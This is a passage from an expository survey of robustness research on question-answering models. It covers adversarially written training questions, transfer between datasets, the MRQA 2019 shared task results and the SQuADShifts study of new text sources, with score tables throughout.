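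The researchers' own dataset, AdvQA, had the highest AdvScore in 2024, at 0.31. They used AdvScore to reward the dataset's writers, so the result is not independent evidence of its quality. Models have improved a great deal since 2024, so the remaining margins have probably shrunk.

### A randomized comparison of training questions

An easy test may still be useful as training data. But comparing a new adversarial dataset with an older ordinary one cannot show whether the adversarial procedure helps, because the datasets may also differ in their passages, workers and pay. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) removed most of these differences by randomly assigning workers to the adversarial or the ordinary procedure.

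The study involved 984 workers, of whom 741 wrote questions. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool ELECTRA, and a third wrote ordinary questions with no model present. All three groups wrote five questions per passage for the same 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article. Base pay was 75 cents per five questions for all three. The two adversarial groups also earned 15 cents for each question on which the model's F1 fell below 40, so workers who fooled the model every time earned twice the base pay.

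The study cost about $50,000 and produced more than 150,000 questions, but Kaushik and colleagues trained on only a part of them. For the BERT experiment they kept the passages on which at least one question had fooled BERT. Suppose that two of the five adversarial questions on a passage did so. They then built three training sets:

- The "fooled" set contains the two questions that fooled BERT.
- The "random" set contains two questions drawn at random from the same five, whether or not they fooled BERT.
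- The ordinary set contains two questions drawn at random from the five that the third group wrote on the same passage.

Each set has about 11,300 training questions, with the same number on every passage. A difference between the "random" and ordinary sets comes from the writing process, since workers trying to fool a model may write differently even when they fail. A difference between the "fooled" and "random" sets comes from keeping only the questions that fooled the model. The second comparison somewhat understates the effect of this selection, because a random draw will also include some questions that fooled BERT.

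Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA ten times on each set, then tested the models on AdversarialQA and 12 other datasets from the 2019 MRQA shared task, a competition on question answering across datasets. These 12 only partly overlap with the 12 that the competition held out for its final test. The table gives EM scores for two of the models. The last row is the plain average of the paper's scores for the 11 datasets other than DROP.

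| Test | RoBERTa, "fooled" | RoBERTa, "random" | RoBERTa, ordinary | BERT, "fooled" | BERT, "random" | BERT, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written against RoBERTa | 21.9 | 21.3 | 12.8 | 11.0 | 12.4 | 9.1 |
| Written against BERT | 30.2 | 31.3 | 20.0 | 14.6 | 16.4 | 14.0 |
| Written against BiDAF | 46.3 | 48.0 | 40.0 | 25.1 | 29.6 | 30.1 |
| DROP | 34.1 | 38.1 | 24.4 | 11.5 | 14.4 | 14.6 |
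| Average of 11 other datasets | 38.3 | 43.0 | 45.7 | 24.5 | 31.6 | 34.9 |

RoBERTa clearly benefited from training on adversarial questions when it was tested on them. After training on questions that fooled BERT, RoBERTa scored 9.1, 10.2 and 6.3 points higher on the three AdversarialQA sets than after training on ordinary questions (the last two differences are 9.3 and 6.2 in the paper's text). BERT benefited much less, and it did better on the questions written against BiDAF after training on ordinary questions.

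On 9 of the 12 other datasets, BERT did significantly better after training on ordinary questions than after training on the "fooled" set, and on six of those the gap was more than 10 points. On BioASQ, a set of questions about biomedical research, it scored 35.1 with ordinary questions and 23.5 with the "fooled" set. Unstable training may explain some of this gap, since BERT's BioASQ scores varied about three times as much between runs with the "fooled" set. RoBERTa's scores were steadier, but it still scored 5.7 points lower on BioASQ with the "fooled" set.

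Training on adversarial questions often improves scores on DROP, however. RoBERTa gained about 10 points from the "fooled" set and ELECTRA gained 2.4, though BERT trained on the new questions alone did not benefit. Workers also wrote DROP's questions against a live model, so the gains fit the general pattern that adversarial training helps mainly on tests written the same way.

On AdversarialQA, RoBERTa did about as well when trained on "random" questions as on "fooled" ones, so the gain comes from trying to fool the model, and succeeding adds almost nothing. On the 11 other datasets, writing questions to fool the model lowered RoBERTa's score by about 3 points, and keeping only the questions that succeeded lowered it by about 5 more. For BERT, the two drops were about 3 and 7 points.

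One possible reason is that the successes include more faulty questions. If a worker highlights the wrong answer and the model gives the right one, the question counts as a success. Reviewers checked only about a fifth of the questions, so some of these errors probably remained in the training data.

The adversarial questions also had a different mix of types. Of the 1,130 validation questions in each set, 148 began with "when" in the ordinary set, 103 in the "random" set and 50 in the "fooled" set. Workers probably asked for fewer dates because BERT was good at finding them. Avoiding these questions makes sense for a worker who wants the bonus, but it leaves fewer common questions for training the model. Kaushik and colleagues suggest having workers edit existing questions instead of writing new ones, so that the mix shifts less.

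Mixing in other data reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Kaushik and colleagues repeated the experiment after adding to each training set a separate set of 23,100 ordinary questions, on which BERT and ELECTRA had originally trained. RoBERTa averaged 47.4 EM on the 11 other datasets when trained on these original questions alone. Adding the "fooled" set lowered this to 42.1, adding the "random" set left it almost unchanged at 47.1, and adding new ordinary questions raised it to 48.4. BERT did poorly with the original questions alone and improved with every addition, most of all with the new ordinary questions.

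### Why Bartolo and colleagues found better transfer

Bartolo and colleagues had reached a more favourable conclusion a year earlier. They also trained models on 10,000 adversarial or 10,000 ordinary questions about the same passages, and reported that training on the adversarial questions transfers well to ordinary datasets. The table shows RoBERTa's F1 on SQuAD, DROP and Natural Questions, whose questions come from people using a search engine.

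| Training questions | SQuAD | Natural Questions | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SQuAD | 82.8 | 62.8 | 39.4 |
| Written against BiDAF | 80.0 | 66.9 | 55.4 |
| Written against BERT | 75.1 | 63.6 | 52.6 |
| Written against RoBERTa | 72.1 | 61.6 | 51.2 |

The good transfer comes mostly from questions written against BiDAF, a weak model by then. Scores on the two ordinary datasets fall as the targeted model gets stronger. Kaushik and colleagues targeted only strong models, BERT and ELECTRA, so the two studies disagree much less when compared on matching targets. In both, RoBERTa lost several points on SQuAD when trained on questions that had beaten BERT.

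The studies still disagree about Natural Questions. Compared with training on ordinary questions, training on questions that beat BERT lowered RoBERTa's score on that dataset by 6.3 EM points in the randomized study but raised it by 1.9 in Bartolo and colleagues' *Beat the AI*. The different comparison groups may explain this. In *Beat the AI*, the ordinary questions came from SQuAD, which was collected four years earlier and whose questions often stay close to the wording of the passage. In the randomized study, workers from the same pool wrote the ordinary and adversarial questions at the same time. Bartolo and colleagues also tuned their models on validation questions from each outside dataset, which may have helped a model adapt to the dataset.

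The randomized study gives stronger evidence than *Beat the AI* on whether to collect training questions adversarially, because it controls for who wrote the questions and covers 12 outside datasets instead of two. *Beat the AI* is more informative about which model to write questions against. Questions written against a weak model stay closer to ordinary ones, and training on them still helps a strong model answer hard ones. RoBERTa was tested on questions written to defeat it. It scored 39.9 F1 after training on questions written against BiDAF, 41.0 after training on questions written against RoBERTa itself, and only 22.1 after training on ordinary SQuAD questions.

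BiDAF could not learn from any of the adversarial sets. It scored 54.3 F1 on SQuAD after training on 10,000 ordinary questions and about 20 after training on 10,000 adversarial ones, and it did no better on the questions written against it. The value of adversarial training questions therefore depends on both the model trained on them and the model that workers tried to beat.

### Generating adversarial questions automatically

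Writing questions that beat a model takes time, so researchers can collect only a limited number. In *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021), Bartolo and a partly new team therefore trained a program to imitate the human writers. One network picks spans in a passage that could serve as answers. A second, trained on questions from SQuAD and AdversarialQA, writes a question for each span.

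The questions used to train the generator affect the style of the questions it produces. For a passage about the actors who have played the Master, a television character, it produced "Who portrayed the Master in the 2007 episode 'Utopia'?" after training on SQuAD. After training on AdversarialQA, it produced "Who played the Master first, Derek Jacobi or John Simm?", which requires a comparison.

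Generated questions often do not match their intended answers, so the program tests each one on six question-answering models. It keeps the question if at least five models give the intended answer. If fewer than five do, but at least two give the same answer, it uses that answer as the reference. If no two models give the same answer, it discards the question.

The team trained RoBERTa on about 315,000 generated questions and then on SQuAD and AdversarialQA. This model scored 58.0 F1 on the test questions written against RoBERTa, compared with 53.1 for a copy trained only on the human-written questions. Adding the generated questions also raised scores on 9 of the 12 datasets that Kaushik and colleagues had used.

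The researchers then ran a live contest much like the one Bowman and Dahl recommend. They assigned workers at random to one of four versions of RoBERTa and paid a bonus for each question that beat it. An expert checked every apparent success. The team computed each worker's share of questions that validly beat the model, then averaged these shares so that the busiest workers would not dominate the result.

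| RoBERTa's training data | Share of questions that beat it |
|---|---|
| SQuAD | 20.7% |
| SQuAD and AdversarialQA | 17.6% |
| The same, plus 315,000 generated questions | 8.8% |
| The same, plus 1.5 million more generated questions | 12.3% |

The last two models scored almost the same on AdversarialQA, yet people found one of them noticeably easier to beat. A model's score on a fixed set of adversarial questions is evidently an imperfect predictor of how it will do against people who can adapt to it.

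Training on the generated questions made RoBERTa more robust by both measures, but the results do not show that it mattered whether the questions were adversarial. No version of the model was trained on an equal number of generated questions in the ordinary SQuAD style, so the benefit may come partly or wholly from having more data. The filter also favours questions that existing models answer the same way, which would remove some of the hardest. In the randomized study, which held the number of questions constant, models trained on adversarial questions did worse on most outside datasets. The two results are compatible if adding many varied questions to the training data helps a model whether or not they were written to defeat one.

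### Writing against a model that keeps improving

One round may be too few to judge the method. If workers keep finding the same weakness, their questions will teach a model little else. When researchers retrain the model on those questions and have the workers attack it again, the old trick stops working and the workers have to find a new one. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) repeated this for 20 rounds in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*.

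Their task was natural language inference, not question answering. Workers wrote statements about a passage, and the model judged whether each statement followed from it. To make many rounds affordable, the researchers used only ten passages. They ran three procedures in parallel and collected 550 new statements per round in each. In the first, workers wrote without a model. In the second, they tried to fool the same RoBERTa model in every round. In the third, they tried to fool a RoBERTa model trained on all the statements from earlier rounds. At least three other workers checked every statement.

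The final test had nearly 1,000 statements about the same ten passages. Researchers wrote them by hand without a model present, so the test's design did not favour adversarial training. For the first four rounds, ordinary statements produced the most accurate model. Then its accuracy levelled off, while the models trained on adversarial statements kept improving. After 20 rounds, the model trained on statements written against the updated RoBERTa made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary statements. It reached 84.4% accuracy, compared with 93.2% for people.

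The statements themselves may explain this result. Those written against the updated model were longer, more complex and more varied, and they contained fewer shortcuts. A model that saw the statement without the passage could guess the label 75.4% of the time for ordinary statements and 69.7% for these. A model may need many examples to benefit from such variety, which would explain the slow start. Each of these statements cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, but Wallace and colleagues judged the extra accuracy worth it.

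These results suggest that a single round, as in the randomized study, may underestimate what adversarial collection can achieve. However, by the end the models had trained on about 700 statements about each passage, and the test used the same passages. Wallace and colleagues also tested the models on two outside inference datasets, HANS and a part of MNLI, where all three procedures gave about the same accuracy. None produced a model noticeably more accurate than the starting RoBERTa model, which had not trained on any of the new statements.

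## How do models fare on datasets they were not trained on?

Jia and Liang's misleading sentences and Bartolo and colleagues' adversarial questions were designed to cause mistakes. Most users aren't trying to make a reading-comprehension model fail, but they may give one trained on Wikipedia a news story or a textbook chapter. Such natural distribution shifts can also lower its score. Researchers measure this effect by training a model on one dataset and testing it on others.

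### Training on one dataset and testing on others

In *Learning and Evaluating General Linguistic Intelligence* (2019), Yogatama, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues asked whether a model that does well on SQuAD can answer questions in general or only those in SQuAD. They trained a BERT model on SQuAD, where it scored 86.5 F1, and tested it on four other datasets with no further training. It scored 77.5 on QA-SRL, which asks who did what in a single sentence, and 56.2 on QuAC, in which a student questions a teacher about a Wikipedia article. It scored 55.3 on QA-ZRE, whose questions come from templates, and only 35.6 on TriviaQA, which pairs quiz questions with web pages.

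A second model, built on an older pretrained network, ELMo, scored lower than BERT on SQuAD (81.8) but higher on QA-ZRE (60.2 to 55.3). Yogatama and colleagues concluded that there is a substantial gap between learning a task and learning a dataset. Their figures don't show how wide the gap is, because TriviaQA may be harder than SQuAD. Measuring the gap also requires the TriviaQA score of a model trained on TriviaQA.

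Talmor and Berant (2019) made that comparison across ten datasets in *MultiQA*. They trained a separate BERT model on each of the larger datasets, using 75,000 questions each time so that training-set size would not affect the result. The table gives exact match for four of them. NewsQA has questions about CNN articles, and SearchQA has questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The passages for SearchQA and this version of TriviaQA are snippets from Google searches.

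| Trained on | Tested on SQuAD | Tested on NewsQA | Tested on SearchQA | Tested on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 78.0 | 31.8 | 8.4 | 37.8 |
| NewsQA | 60.4 | 46.0 | 10.1 | 37.6 |
| SearchQA | 23.3 | 12.7 | 52.2 | 53.2 |
| TriviaQA | 36.3 | 18.8 | 39.2 | 60.7 |

On every dataset, the model trained on that dataset scored best. SearchQA and TriviaQA transfer well to each other, since both have trivia questions and web snippets, and SQuAD and NewsQA transfer fairly well too. Transfer between the two pairs can be much worse. The SQuAD model scored 8.4 on SearchQA, while SearchQA's own model scored 52.2. Averaged over all the test sets, training on the most helpful other dataset gave a score 31.5% lower than training on the target dataset. This average understates the loss to expect in practice, when one doesn't already know which other dataset will help most.

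Talmor and Berant attribute the losses to differences in the passages, the wording of the questions and the kind of reasoning required. They could isolate the effect of the passages in TriviaQA, where the same questions come with several sets of passages. On Google snippets, a model trained on those snippets scored 60.7, while a model trained on the same questions with Wikipedia pages scored 48.4.

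The form of the question can matter even more. A WikiHop question gives only the name of a thing and a relation to look up, rather than a full sentence. None of the models trained on 75,000 questions from other datasets scored above 12.6 on it. A model first trained on a mixture of datasets scored 50.5 after fine-tuning on at most 15,000 WikiHop questions, so the low scores were not due to a basic inability to do the task. However, some of the gain may have come from learning WikiHop's own shortcuts rather than from getting used to the question format.

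Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, repeated this kind of test with five datasets and kept the unanswerable questions. Every model again did worse on datasets it was not trained on. A BERT model trained on SQuAD 2.0 scored 41.1 F1 on NewsQA, compared with 60.1 for one trained on NewsQA.

Some transfer scores are less impressive than they look. A model trained on Natural Questions scored 53.5 on SQuAD 2.0. But when Sen and Saffari deleted the questions from the same test, a model trained on SQuAD 2.0 still scored 49.5, largely because it got credit for declining to answer. The Natural Questions model may also have gotten much of its score by declining.

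Sen and Saffari also counted how many of the five models answered each question correctly. When a question shared more words with the passage, more models got it right if it was answerable, and fewer did if it was unanswerable. This is what one would expect if the models treated shared words as a sign that the passage contained the answer. The reliance on word matching that Jia and Liang exposed on SQuAD is apparently common to models trained on quite different datasets.

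### Training on several datasets at once

A model that picks up the quirks of its training set might do better if it is trained on several sets with different quirks. Yogatama and colleagues trained one BERT model jointly on five question-answering datasets and two inference datasets. It scored 85.4 F1 on SQuAD, almost as high as a model trained on SQuAD alone, and 72.5 on TriviaQA, where the SQuAD-only model scored 35.6. One network can evidently learn several datasets at once, but these are in-distribution scores because the model had trained on all of the datasets. They also trained a BERT model on other datasets and related tasks, and it scored 62.9 on SQuAD before it had trained on any SQuAD questions, which is a fairer indication of transfer.

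The order of training matters too. When Yogatama and colleagues trained a model on SQuAD first and TriviaQA afterwards, its SQuAD score fell rapidly. Training on a random mix of the two datasets avoided this.

Talmor and Berant trained a model on a mixture of datasets and tested it on others. They took 15,000 questions from each of five large datasets, which kept the total at 75,000. On average, this model scored only 3.7% lower than the best single-dataset model for each target. The best single dataset varied from target to target (HotpotQA for DROP, TriviaQA for questions typed into a search engine), so the mixture is the safer choice when it isn't known what kind of questions the model will be given.

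Enlarging the training mixture from 37,000 to 375,000 questions raised scores on five unseen datasets by an average of 26%. Most of that average comes from DROP, where exact match rose from a very low 6.3 to 11.3, a large relative gain. The average gain on the other four datasets was 13%.

A large BERT model trained on the largest mixture was also more resistant to misleading sentences, scoring 73.1 F1 on AddSent, compared with 66.3 for the ordinary version. It had also trained on several times as many questions, so the improvement may come from the quantity of data as much as its variety. Sen and Saffari, who did not train on mixtures, recommend that researchers report a new model's performance on several relevant datasets.

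### The 2019 shared task

By 2019 there were many question-answering datasets, but they came in different formats and each study chose its own. The organisers of the Machine Reading for Question Answering (MRQA) workshop therefore set up a competition with fixed training and test data. They converted 18 datasets to one format and divided them into three groups of six (Fisch, Talmor and colleagues, 2019, *MRQA 2019 Shared Task*).

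The first group, used for training, consisted of SQuAD, NewsQA, TriviaQA, SearchQA, Natural Questions and HotpotQA (whose questions require combining two Wikipedia paragraphs). It supplied about 517,000 training questions. Teams could use some development questions from the second group to compare versions of their systems, but not for training. They were not told which datasets were in the third group. The MRQA rules barred training on any other question-answering data but allowed unlabelled text and publicly available pretrained models.

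Ten teams took part. The organisers ranked them by macro-average F1 over the 12 datasets in the second and third groups. Most of these datasets contributed about 1,500 test questions, though BioProcess and QAST had only about 220 each.

The conversion followed a few rules:

- The answer had to appear word for word in the passage.
- Passages made up of several documents or paragraphs became one text, cut off after 800 tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks).
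- Unanswerable questions were left out.
- For multiple-choice datasets, the organisers kept the correct option if the passage contained it and threw away the wrong ones. They also removed questions that make no sense without the options, such as those beginning "which of the following".

A common format allows one program to score every dataset and an extractive model to attempt all of them. The organisers considered turning everything into multiple choice instead, but good wrong options are hard to generate. They also tried to create unanswerable questions automatically for datasets that lacked them, but found the results too noisy.

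The rules made some of the original tasks easier. They excluded every DROP question whose answer is a number that has to be calculated, leaving only those answered by words in the passage. Talmor and Berant had found that only about 34,000 of DROP's 96,000 questions fit the extractive format. The organisers also removed the irrelevant paragraphs that HotpotQA normally mixes with its two relevant ones. For Natural Questions, they supplied the part of the Wikipedia page that contains the answer, so a model didn't have to search the whole page. QAST's passages come from hour-long lectures, and they chose a suitable excerpt for each question by hand.

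A high score on the converted version of a dataset therefore does not show that a model would do well on the original. The shared task tests whether a model can handle new kinds of passages and questions when the format stays the same. Unlike SQuAD 2.0, it cannot test whether a model declines to answer when it should.

The conversion also introduced some errors. With the wrong options removed, a multiple-choice question may have more than one reasonable answer in the passage. In six of the datasets, including BioASQ and TREC, answers were matched to passages automatically, so a passage can contain the answer's words without supporting the answer.

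### Who won, and by how much

D-Net, from the Chinese company Baidu, won. It averaged 72.5 F1 on the 12 test datasets, 10.7 points more than the organisers' baseline, a large BERT model trained on a mixture of the six training datasets. The table gives F1 for both systems. The first six datasets had development data, and the last six were hidden.

| Dataset | Passages | BERT-Large baseline | D-Net |
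|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ | Biomedical abstracts | 66.6 | 75.3 |
| DROP | Wikipedia | 43.5 | 61.5 |
| DuoRC | Film plots | 55.1 | 66.6 |
| RACE | English exams for Chinese pupils | 41.4 | 53.5 |
| RelationExtraction | Wikipedia sentences | 84.7 | 89.0 |
| TextbookQA | School science textbooks | 53.2 | 67.6 |
| BioProcess | A biology textbook | 63.6 | 75.6 |
| ComplexWebQuestions | Web snippets | 59.1 | 68.3 |
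| MCTest | Children's stories | 72.2 | 80.8 |
| QAMR | Wikipedia sentences | 67.4 | 76.1 |
| QAST | Lecture transcripts | 80.8 | 88.8 |
| TREC | Wikipedia | 53.6 | 66.8 |

The systems ranked in much the same order on every dataset. D-Net had the highest F1 on ten of the 12. It trailed the top system by 0.4 points on RACE and by 1.2 on QAST, a difference of two or three answers on QAST's 220 questions. By exact match, D-Net came first on only seven datasets, and just one of those was hidden.

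The order was also much the same on the datasets the systems had trained on, as the averages for some of them show.

| System | Six training datasets | Six with development data | Six hidden datasets | All 12 test datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-Net (Baidu) | 84.1 | 68.9 | 76.1 | 72.5 |
| Delphi (Apple) | 82.3 | 66.9 | 74.6 | 70.8 |
| FT_XLNet (Harbin) | 82.9 | 66.7 | 74.4 | 70.5 |
| CLER (Fuji Xerox) | 80.2 | 62.5 | 69.7 | 66.1 |
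| BERT-Large baseline | 76.3 | 57.4 | 66.1 | 61.8 |
| BERT-Base baseline | 74.7 | 54.6 | 62.4 | 58.5 |

Fisch and colleagues report a very strong correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores. It is therefore hard to tell from the ranking whether D-Net won because it coped better with unfamiliar data or because it was better at reading comprehension in general.

### What made the better systems better

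The top three systems all used XLNet, while the baselines and most of the lower-ranked systems used BERT. D-Net combined an XLNet model with one based on ERNIE 2.0, Baidu's own pretrained network. The systems also differed in other ways, so the ranking alone cannot show how much XLNet contributed.

In *An Exploration of Data Augmentation and Sampling Techniques for Domain-Agnostic Question Answering*, the Apple team (Longpre, Lu and colleagues, 2019) made a more controlled comparison by training small versions of BERT and XLNet in the same way. BERT averaged 58.0 F1 on the six datasets with development data, and XLNet 61.2. In *D-NET*, the winning team (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) also judged the pretrained models to be the most important factor in their results.

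Changes to the training procedure generally made less difference. The most useful one in experiments by Longpre and colleagues at Apple was to train the model to abstain when a segment of a passage did not contain the answer. These models can read only about 512 tokens at a time, so a program splits longer passages into overlapping segments. Nearly half of the training segments did not contain the answer, and the usual practice was to discard them. A model trained that way first sees such segments during the test, where it may confidently choose a vaguely relevant phrase. Keeping them and training the model to abstain on them raised the small XLNet model's average from 59.6 to 61.2 on the outside datasets, and from 74.9 to 79.2 on the training datasets.

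Adding variety to the training data with paraphrases did not improve performance on the outside datasets. The paraphrases were made by translating questions and passages into German and back. A large XLNet model averaged 68.1 F1 on these datasets without the paraphrases and between 65.6 and 67.5 with them, across 12 settings. Rewording existing questions evidently does not have the same effect as training on questions from a different source.

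Another team tried to stop the model from learning what is peculiar to each dataset. Lee, Kim and Park (2019), in *Domain-agnostic Question-Answering with Adversarial Training*, trained a second network, the discriminator, alongside the question-answering model. Despite the name, the method involves no adversarial examples. The discriminator looks at the model's internal representation of a question and passage and guesses which of the six training datasets they came from. The question-answering model has to find the answer and also keep the discriminator guessing, so it minimises

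L = L_QA + λ × L_adv

Here L_QA is the usual penalty for wrong answers. L_adv measures how far the discriminator's guesses are from giving all six datasets equal probability, and λ, which Lee and colleagues set to 0.01, is the weight on L_adv. The hope is that a model whose representation no longer reveals which dataset an example came from will rely on features that all the datasets share, and that these features will also work on new datasets.

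The method raised average F1 over the 12 test datasets by 1.9 points for BERT-Base, but by only 0.4 for BERT-Large. The BERT-Large average combines large gains and losses. Compared with the baseline, the method scored 5.2 points higher on TREC and 4.8 higher on TextbookQA, but 6.1 lower on BioASQ. It did better on seven datasets and worse on five. Removing information about the source may sometimes remove information that the model needs, or the shared features may not suit biomedical abstracts. The scores are consistent with either explanation.

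### A low score can mean a hard dataset

D-Net did better on the six hidden datasets, which nobody could prepare for, than on the six with development data, averaging 76.1 against 68.9. The BERT-Large baseline shows almost the same difference, 66.1 against 57.4, and so do all the other systems. The hidden datasets were probably easier. They include children's stories and single sentences from Wikipedia, whereas the other group includes DROP and the high-school exams in RACE.

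An out-of-distribution score depends on both how hard a dataset is and how far it is from the training data. In Talmor and Berant's experiments, a model trained on NewsQA scored 60.4 EM on SQuAD, which it had never seen, but only 46.0 on NewsQA itself. People scored only 46.5 on NewsQA when its creators tested them, so the model's low score there is not a sign of poor learning.

Li and colleagues tried to find out what made some test datasets harder for D-Net. When they grouped the datasets by passage source, D-Net averaged 72.4 F1 on those with passages from Wikipedia, the web or news, as in training, and 72.6 on the rest. They also grouped the datasets by the skill required. D-Net averaged 79.2 on those that mainly require matching a question to a passage, 68.7 on those that require reasoning, and 61.5 on DROP, the only one they classed as arithmetic.

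Unfamiliar passages thus seem to matter less than the kind of question. But the comparison is rough, because each group contains few datasets and they differ in many other ways. It also doesn't separate the effect of a dataset's difficulty from the effect of its difference from the training data. Li and colleagues classify five of the six training datasets as requiring only matching, so the reasoning datasets are both harder and less like the data the model was trained on.

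### What a little target data can fix

Fine-tuning a model on a few examples from an unfamiliar dataset measures the effect of unfamiliarity more directly. Fisch and colleagues did this with the BERT-Large baseline, following the idea of Liu, Schwartz and Smith's inoculation method. They fine-tuned the baseline separately on the development questions of each dataset in the second group, using between 674 and 2,948 questions per dataset. If the baseline trailed D-Net mainly because its training data lacked the right kind of questions, these examples should have let it catch up.

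The baseline overtook D-Net on only one of the six datasets, RelationExtraction, where it rose from 84.7 to 90.6 F1 against D-Net's 89.0. The questions in that dataset come from templates about a limited number of relations, so even a small sample is very informative. On DROP the baseline rose from 43.5 to 52.1, still well below D-Net's 61.5, and on BioASQ it gained less than two points. Its average over the six datasets rose from 57.4 to 62.0, compared with 68.9 for D-Net, which had not trained on any of them.

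Fisch and colleagues conclude that D-Net was a stronger model overall, which fits its higher scores on the training datasets. Because they did not fine-tune D-Net on the target datasets, the experiment does not show how much its scores suffered from not having trained on them. A larger sample might also have helped the baseline more, as up to 15,000 questions did for Talmor and Berant's model on WikiHop. But for a team with only one or two thousand questions from a new source, switching to a better pretrained model would usually have helped more than fine-tuning the old one.

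## How much of the drop comes from the text alone?

When a model trained on SQuAD does worse on another dataset, unfamiliar text is only one possible reason. The question writers, the interface and the usual length of a reference answer may all have changed along with the passages. Datasets also vary in difficulty. Human scores on SQuAD and NewsQA, for example, differ by 10 F1 points. To isolate the effect of unfamiliar text, Miller and colleagues repeated SQuAD's collection procedure and changed only the source of the passages.

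### Repeating SQuAD's procedure

The researchers used SQuAD's original code where they could get it, and collected questions on passages from four sources:

- 48 Wikipedia articles from the same list of 10,000 that SQuAD had sampled, none of them in SQuAD's training or development data, as they read in about June 2016, when SQuAD appeared
- 797 *New York Times* articles from 2015
- 1,969 Reddit posts from January 2016
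- 1,909 Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products

The four SQuADShifts test sets use passages matched in length to SQuAD's. The crowdworkers had SQuAD's original interface and instructions, the same time per task and the same hourly pay, adjusted for inflation. Each set has between 7,938 and 10,065 questions.

The new data collection did not match SQuAD's exactly. SQuAD had recruited workers through a platform that no longer existed when the new sets were made, and its workers wrote questions on whole articles, while the new workers handled at most five paragraphs at a time. The new Wikipedia set helps check the effect of such differences, because its passages come from the same source as SQuAD's.

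Miller and colleagues then ran more than 100 models from the SQuAD leaderboard, a public ranking where developers upload working programs. They kept each model's original settings, so nobody could adapt a model to the new questions.

### Had researchers overused the test set?

A lower score on new questions might also mean that the old score was too high. For almost four years, developers had submitted models to the same SQuAD test set and built on the ones that scored well. Some of their gains might fit the accidents of that set and disappear on fresh questions, a problem called adaptive overfitting. To separate it from the effect of new text, Miller and colleagues split the difference between a model's results on two test sets into three gaps:

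L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

L is the model's loss, a measure of error such as 100 minus F1. S is the original test set, and D is the distribution of questions that the same procedure might have produced. S′ and D′ are the new test set and its distribution.

- L_S − L_D is the adaptivity gap. It is negative if developers have overfitted to S, because the model then makes fewer errors on S than on other questions of the same kind.
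- L_D − L_D′ is the distribution gap, the effect of moving to a different kind of data.
- L_D′ − L_S′ is the generalization gap, which depends on which questions happened to end up in the new set. With thousands of questions it is small. On the new Wikipedia set, the margin of error for a model's score averaged 0.6 F1 points either way.

For the new Wikipedia set, D and D′ should be almost the same, so any large drop would point to overfitting. The average drop was only 1.5 points.

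The old and new scores also lie close to a straight line, and XLNet comes first on both tests. If the models had overfit, the scores of the later, higher-scoring ones would have kept rising on the old test but leveled off on the new one. Better models did lose slightly more (2.7 points for XLNet against 0.7 for BiDAF), which is consistent with overfitting. But the study's human test-takers, who had not spent years adapting to SQuAD, also lost 2.7 points. Slightly harder questions or less consistent reference answers would explain both losses.

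Models showed little sign of overfitting even to the development set, whose answers are public and which developers constantly use to choose between versions of a model. Scores on it closely matched scores on the hidden test set for all but three models, which had trained on the development set directly.

Studies of image recognition reached similar conclusions. Researchers built new test sets for two standard image collections, and accuracy fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet. According to *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026), differences between the old and new images explain most of the drop. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) reports that improvements on the old tests largely carried over to the new ones, and that a meta-analysis of many machine-learning competitions found little substantial overfitting.

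One proposed reason is that models trained on the same benchmark make very similar predictions, so a hundred submissions reveal much less about a test set's chance quirks than a hundred unrelated guesses would. Models with nearly equal scores may still be ranked in the wrong order. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* warns that published differences can arise purely from chance or from tuning on the test set.

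### Scores on news, Reddit and reviews

Overfitting is largely ruled out, so the drops on the other three sets can be attributed to the change of source. The table gives F1 scores. XLNet-123 is a variant of XLNet, and the last row is the average over all the leaderboard models.

| | SQuAD | New Wikipedia | *New York Times* | Reddit | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.1 | 92.4 | 95.0 | 92.2 | 92.1 |
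| XLNet-123 | 94.9 | 92.2 | 92.8 | 84.9 | 85.7 |
| BERT-Large | 92.7 | 90.8 | 90.6 | 81.2 | 80.8 |
| BiDAF | 77.2 | 76.5 | 73.8 | 59.6 | 56.2 |
| Average change, all models | – | −1.5 | −3.8 | −14.0 | −17.4 |

People lost 0.1 points on the *Times*, 2.9 on Reddit and 3.0 on Amazon. The new Wikipedia set is arguably a fairer baseline, because the same procedure produced all four new sets. Against that baseline, people lost only about 0.3 points on Amazon, while the models still lost about 16.

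Three members of the research team provided the human baseline by answering about 1,000 questions from each set after practising on SQuAD. Their scores reflect the ability of careful, trained readers rather than typical ones.

The gap between people and models is less stark under exact match. People lost about 9 points on both Reddit and Amazon, while the models lost an average of 20.0 on Reddit and 24.8 on Amazon. Since people's F1 hardly changed, they probably found the right part of the passage but chose slightly different start and end points from the crowdworkers. Some of the models' exact-match losses presumably have the same cause.

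The table omits XLNet because its results look like a technical fault. On the *Times* it lost 10.7 F1 points and 38.9 points of exact match, while XLNet-123 lost 2.2 and 3.7. When exact match falls that far but F1 stays at 84.4, the model is usually finding the answer and returning a slightly wrong string. The researchers suspected unusual punctuation characters, but standardising them did not help.

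### The line between old and new scores

A model's SQuAD score is a good predictor of its score on each new set. When Miller and colleagues plotted the new scores against the SQuAD scores, a straight line accounted for 97% of the variation between models on the *Times*, 90% on Reddit and 89% on Amazon. Progress on SQuAD had therefore brought progress on unfamiliar text too, although models still scored well below people on it.

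The slopes were 1.02 for the *Times*, 1.19 for Reddit and 1.36 for Amazon. A slope of 1.36 means that a model one point better on SQuAD tends to be 1.36 points better on Amazon. BERT-Large lost 11.9 points on Amazon and BiDAF lost 21.0, but this difference may partly reflect the scoring scale rather than greater robustness, because each point gained at a higher score removes a larger share of a model's remaining errors. Rising from 94 to 95 removes a sixth of them, while rising from 60 to 61 removes a fortieth.

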